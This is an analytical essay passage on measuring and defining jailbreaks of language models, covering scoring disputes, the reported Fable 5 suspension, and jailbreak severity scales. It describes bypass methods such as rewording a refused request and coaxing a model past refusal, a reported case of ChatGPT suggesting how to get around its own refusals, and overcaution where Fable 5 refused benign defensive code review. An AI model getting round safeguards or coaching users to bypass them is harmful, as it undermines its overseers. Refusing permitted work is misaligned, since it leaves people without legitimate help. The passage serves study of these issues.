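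This criticism applies less to the 2023 results for DAN and similar prompts than to many others. Shen and colleagues required an actual answer, and Liu and colleagues judged the replies themselves, so neither study was likely to count a reply in which the detective names nobody as a success. Wei and colleagues were more lenient and counted any on-topic reply. None of the three studies required answers to be correct, so a fluent but made-up answer could have counted as a success in any of them.

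### One set of replies, three verdicts

Scoring is still a problem. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tried eight attack methods on three small, publicly downloadable models, with 50 harmful requests for each model. They scored the results by searching for refusal phrases, by using a specially trained classifier, and by having a language model follow StrongREJECT's instructions.

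One method succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the language model. It ranked first of the eight methods by the first two measures and last by the third. Nguyen and colleagues then read the 50 replies that the scoring process had selected for one of the models and found that 31 only restated the request.

The strictest scorer is not necessarily the most accurate. For another method, the classifier found no successes, while the language model found a 37.3% success rate. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a disagreement between scorers doesn't show which one is wrong. Finding out would take human judgements of the individual replies, like those Souly's team had paid for.

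The number of tries matters as well. Many studies count a request as jailbroken if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, and a paper could report either number. Nguyen and colleagues also sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 100 times without any jailbreak. Every request succeeded at least once according to the phrase search, and half did according to the language model's judgement.

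A success rate based on many attempts means little unless the plain question gets just as many. Shen et al. and Liu et al. avoided this problem by counting each reply separately and asking the plain questions five times too. Their rates describe a single attempt, and a user who kept trying would probably have done better.

Xu and colleagues add in *SoK* that two attacks with the same success rate can differ in how consistently they work from run to run and whether they work on other models. They therefore want researchers to stop relying on success rates alone.

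### Hours instead of percentages

By 2025, testers of the leading models often reported how long it took to find a jailbreak, as well as how often one worked. Time is a useful measure when experts eventually succeed against every model. Davies reported that every system the UK AI Security Institute had tested was vulnerable, but that over six months the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Protection varied by type of misuse, with jailbreaks for biological misuse taking about five hours to find and those for other harmful content about ten minutes.

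In January 2026, Anthropic reported the strongest result so far for a defence. Testers made 198,000 attempts against its new safety classifiers over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. An earlier version had reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but someone found a universal jailbreak for it in a public contest.

The January claim depends on a strict definition of a universal attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the report, an attack counted as universal only if it got answers to all eight target questions in about as much detail as an undefended model would give. The questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The test didn't cover hate speech or phishing emails, which the classifiers weren't built to stop.

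A defence can pass any test of whether it blocks jailbreaks by refusing everything, so the share of harmless requests it refuses also matters. Anthropic reports a share of 0.05% during a month of real use.

Three months after Anthropic's report, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS. This doesn't contradict the January result, because the model, defences and testers were all different. CNAS also uses a looser definition than eight out of eight. It calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests, and it considers the original DAN universal by that standard.

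But six hours is not long, and Anthropic's later model, Claude Fable 5, did little better. CNAS notes that the institute jailbroke it within hours for single exchanges, and within days for longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The company also reproduces the jailbreaks people report, fixes them and tests again, which suggests it expects people to find more.

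### Five judges and a vote

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, published in June 2026 and since revised to add a newer model, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Other AI models wrote most of the attacks. To filter out empty successes, five language models from five different companies judged every reply that the first automatic scorer had marked as a success, and at least four had to agree that it was harmful.

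Depending on the model and the kind of attack, between 15.5% and 93.8% of the apparent successes received the four votes out of five needed to confirm them. One judge rated 20% of the replies harmful, while the other four rated 58% to 67% harmful. The confirmed rates therefore depend heavily on the four-vote requirement, and a simple majority would have produced higher rates.

Fixed templates like those people shared in 2023 had almost stopped working. Franco tried six kinds, including DAN-style role play, in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. The judges confirmed 80 successes against Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%). Even if all 80 had come from the DAN-style prompts, their success rate would have been about 1%. The questions and scoring differ from those of 2023, but not by nearly enough to explain a fall from 68.5%.

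Attacks succeeded more often when an AI model tailored them to each request. Across the two kinds of tailored attack that Franco used on all three models, the success rate was 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 had the highest rate even though it was the newest model, but its tests also used a newer attacking model, which may account for part of the difference.

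## Disputes over whether something was a jailbreak, 2024 to 2026

Researchers who test jailbreaks can decide what counts as one before they see any replies, but people in a legal or political dispute usually choose a definition after the event, when they know which one would help them.

### Two arguments in court

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. As evidence, it attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. In a February 2024 motion in Manhattan federal court, OpenAI said the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. According to the motion, the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts and "deceptive prompts" that broke OpenAI's terms of use and included parts of the articles. Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, replied that the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence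 of copying.

If ChatGPT produced the Times passages only when hacked, they would reveal little about what ordinary users get, and it would be harder to argue that the chatbot competes with a newspaper subscription. If the passages came from normal use, OpenAI was giving Times articles to anyone who asked. Even if the method was a hack, GPT-4 could hardly have continued an article word for word without learning from the text. In April 2025 the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead.

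OpenAI made a related argument in November 2025, in its answer to a lawsuit by Matthew and Maria Raine. They had sued the company in a California court that August, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the chatbot. It said that its terms forbid users to bypass protective measures, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines allege that ChatGPT itself told Adam what kind of explanation for his requests would allow it to answer.

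OpenAI's description shifts responsibility towards the user, while the family's treats the weak safeguard as a product defect. Someone who gives a false reason after a refusal is trying to get past a restriction, which is enough for a jailbreak under NIST's definition. Meeting that definition doesn't settle who was responsible, especially if the chatbot suggested the false reason.

In both cases, OpenAI had an interest in saying that someone had bypassed its restrictions, whereas in June 2026 Anthropic had an interest in saying that nobody had got very far past its own.

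### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work and Claude Fable 5 to the public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. A jailbreak that removed all of those safeguards would in effect give the public access to Mythos 5.

Three days later the US government issued an export control order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

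The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the report in a phone call with the White House. It was unclear why Amazon had been testing the model.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he described the source as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. He said that officials had warned Anthropic, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". He said the government would lift the order once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

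If this is accurate, officials had some reason to hurry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Someone the government trusted was reporting a gap in the safeguards between that model and the public, and officials could not easily tell how large the gap was.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, described the reported jailbreak as minor. The company complained that the government's letter gave no details and said it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that no leading company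 could release a new model if the government withdrew models for findings like this. Neither this statement nor Anthropic's longer post of 30 June answers Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to fix the flaw.

### A refusal, followed by a patch

Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws. She appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5 to review the code for security problems, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and it did. They took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the fixes.

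Moussouris says this "is not a guardrail bypass". She thinks Fable 5 did what defenders of computer systems need it to do all day, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at defence.

The episode looks very much like a jailbreak under the test in Willison's game, because the model refused a request and then gave much the same information when the researchers reworded the request. As Kahn notes, Fable 5 had to find the flaws before it could fix them, so an attacker can also use a list of fixes to locate the flaws. The researchers were also trying to get past a restriction.

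Moussouris instead asks whether the model should have granted the second request. Anthropic's own rules partly support her view. In a later post, Anthropic lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as a benign use that its safety classifiers aren't supposed to block. It considers it low-risk to find flaws that other tools can also find, but still blocks many such requests as a precaution. On Moussouris's view, Fable 5 was wrong to refuse at first, and the researchers only got around excessive caution.

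One output fits Moussouris's account less well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centred on such demonstrations, which security staff call "proofs of concept". These may be the scripts Moussouris describes as tests, since a good way to test a fix is to try the attack it should stop. But Anthropic lists developing exploits among the high-risk activities it wants Fable 5 to block.

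Anthropic's main answer is that the demonstration wasn't special. It gave the same task to at least eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all of them could produce it. This is persuasive evidence that the demonstration added little danger, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale. It is weaker evidence that no jailbreak took place, because a safeguard can fail even if what it guards is available elsewhere.

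Moussouris has no obvious financial stake. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In an open letter, about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the order and argued that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report, so their letter is better evidence about AI models in general than about what the researchers had done.

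Other commentators disagreed over whether to call it a jailbreak. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that this "was not a jailbreak" and that the system had worked as intended. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* used "jailbreak" but called what the jailbreak had reportedly unlocked "dual-use", meaning useful to both attackers and defenders.

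### What ended the suspension

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

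Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She was right about at least the second point. The classifier blocks the technique, but Anthropic admits that it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model and one of those that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. The fix may therefore have affected which Anthropic model answers more than whether the user gets an answer.

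The compromise let each side keep its own description of the finding. The administration called it a jailbreak, which gave officials a reason to act at once, a clear condition for stopping, and a way to say that Anthropic had met that condition. Anthropic called the finding narrow and then harmless, so it could patch it without conceding that the suspension had been justified. Moussouris, who wanted defenders to keep a useful tool, proposed a definition that would have left nothing to patch.

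### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

In the post that announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic divided jailbreaks into three kinds according to what they unlock. The division depends on what the company calls a "safety margin". Its classifiers can't perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

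A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the margin, or occasionally to an ambiguous one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour but little else. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

The invented library chatbot, which isn't supposed to reveal the murderer in a detective novel, could also have a safety margin if the library blocked every question about a novel's final chapter. A reader who tricks the chatbot into saying that the final chapter takes place in Brighton has found a minor jailbreak. A reader who gets the murderer's name in a single novel has found a narrow harmful jailbreak, and a prompt that gets the murderer's name in any novel is a universal jailbreak.

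Anthropic wrote on 30 June that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor. On 12 June it had called Amazon's finding "narrow", which in the new scheme means a harmful jailbreak, whereas a minor one is probably harmless. The company had since learned more, and the new label also suited it better.

The categories are useful because they separate whether a jailbreak exists from how much it unlocks. They also give Anthropic a lot of discretion, because it decides where the margin ends and the harmful requests begin, and therefore which jailbreaks are minor.

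### Pliny the Liberator

Anthropic was using a stricter definition of jailbreaking elsewhere. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that the model was "liberated". Pliny posted screenshots of its answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what was supposedly its hidden system prompt.

In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The company said a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. According to Anthropic, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, and the separate classifiers were still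 working. The company also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

If Anthropic is right about the answers, Pliny's announcement was exaggerated. But in 2023, almost everyone used "jailbreaking" to mean getting a model past its refusal. That is enough under Wei and colleagues' definition, whether or not the information is available elsewhere. Under Anthropic's stricter test, most DAN prompts would not have been true jailbreaks.

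The stricter test also conflicts with Anthropic's post of 30 June, which defines jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The safeguards in that post include training the model to decline dangerous requests. A prompt that overcomes only this training has still bypassed one of several safeguards, so it seems to count as a jailbreak, though a minor one.

Anthropic says that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk, and the company publishes these prompts itself. Kevin Liu's extraction of Bing's instructions was a jailbreak under Rao and colleagues' definition, but it would not count as a risk on Anthropic's cybersecurity scale.

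### Five levels of severity

Anthropic published a draft of this scale in July 2026, which it had begun developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), runs from CJS-0 (no severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how much more the jailbreak lets attackers do than they already could with other tools. Breadth is how many targets or types of attack the technique works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get the technique, so a published prompt scores the maximum and one that a trusted tester keeps confidential scores zero.

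The calculation has two steps:

If capability gain = 0, the level is CJS-0.

Otherwise, capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability = a total that determines the initial level.

The assessor can then raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a flaw the company can't fix soon and a jailbreak that becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates the first step with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and the assessor would have gone on to score the other axes. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero because every security scanner already detects it, so the assessor would stop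 at CJS-0.

A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero for breadth, even if the flaw is Log4Shell in 2021. The assessor could make up for this by raising the final level, which Anthropic also allows for a new and critical flaw in widely used software.

Measuring a jailbreak against other tools makes sense for estimating how much danger it adds, since an attacker who can get the same result from an ordinary scanner gains nothing from the jailbreak. But a jailbreak of one company's model can then score as less severe because a competitor releases a model with weaker safeguards, so a low score is not evidence that the jailbroken model's safeguards worked.

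If Anthropic's tests of the other models were right, Amazon's finding provided no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0, however easy it was to find or use. Anthropic had just lost its newest product over such a finding, so it had an obvious interest in a scale that would rate it this way. The reasoning is still sound, but the rating depends heavily on who tests the other models and how thoroughly.

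### Other scales

CNAS had proposed four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Its "universality" and "unlocks" correspond roughly to Anthropic's breadth and capability gain. "Diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. "Depth" is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task in which the model acts as an agent, and it has no counterpart in Anthropic's scale. A jailbreak that fails after one answer is probably much less useful to an attacker than one that lasts through a long task.

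CNAS also wanted government bodies to grade jailbreaks. Under its plan, CAISI and the National Security Agency would set up a standing process to receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. Such a process would have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic disagreed about a finding that few outsiders could examine.

Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, the closest anyone came to adopting Anthropic's scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents "strikingly similar". Anthropic is a founding member of the forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that it helped write the framework. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

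| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or dangerous abilities | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| Range of requests or attacks | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| Ease of obtaining it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
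| Length of task it survives | – | Depth | – |

The forum scores each axis from zero to three. It too measures capability gain against existing tools, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026. A jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline scores zero for capability gain if the attacker could buy an equally good attack on the black market. The forum stresses that a jailbreak with a zero can still be harmful, and that companies should still deal with it through their ordinary policies.

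Both scales cover only cybersecurity. Anthropic's leaves out hate speech and fraud that involves no malicious software, so much of what Wired meant by jailbreaking in 2023 would not receive a score.

### Criticism of the scale

The most detailed criticism, Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, compares Anthropic's proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave companies a common language, but many used the scores alone to decide what to fix first. The scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped using the scores to set deadlines for federal repairs.

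Resilient Cyber expects the same trouble with jailbreaks. A prompt that may only get an embarrassing reply from a customer service chatbot could do serious damage if the model controls a company's servers. Anthropic's four axes don't include what the model has access to. This is a fair objection to using the score as a complete measure of risk, but Anthropic can't know how every customer has connected its model, so each customer would have to assess that part themselves.

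The other objection is that companies would be running a scale that rates their own products. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body take over, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks and is developing a rival scoring system. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project. The Frontier Model Forum's version is open to the same objection, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft founded the forum.

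Scoring also depends on people reporting jailbreaks. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with the company. Anthropic doesn't pay for findings. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* points out that Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is much more closed. It attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risks.
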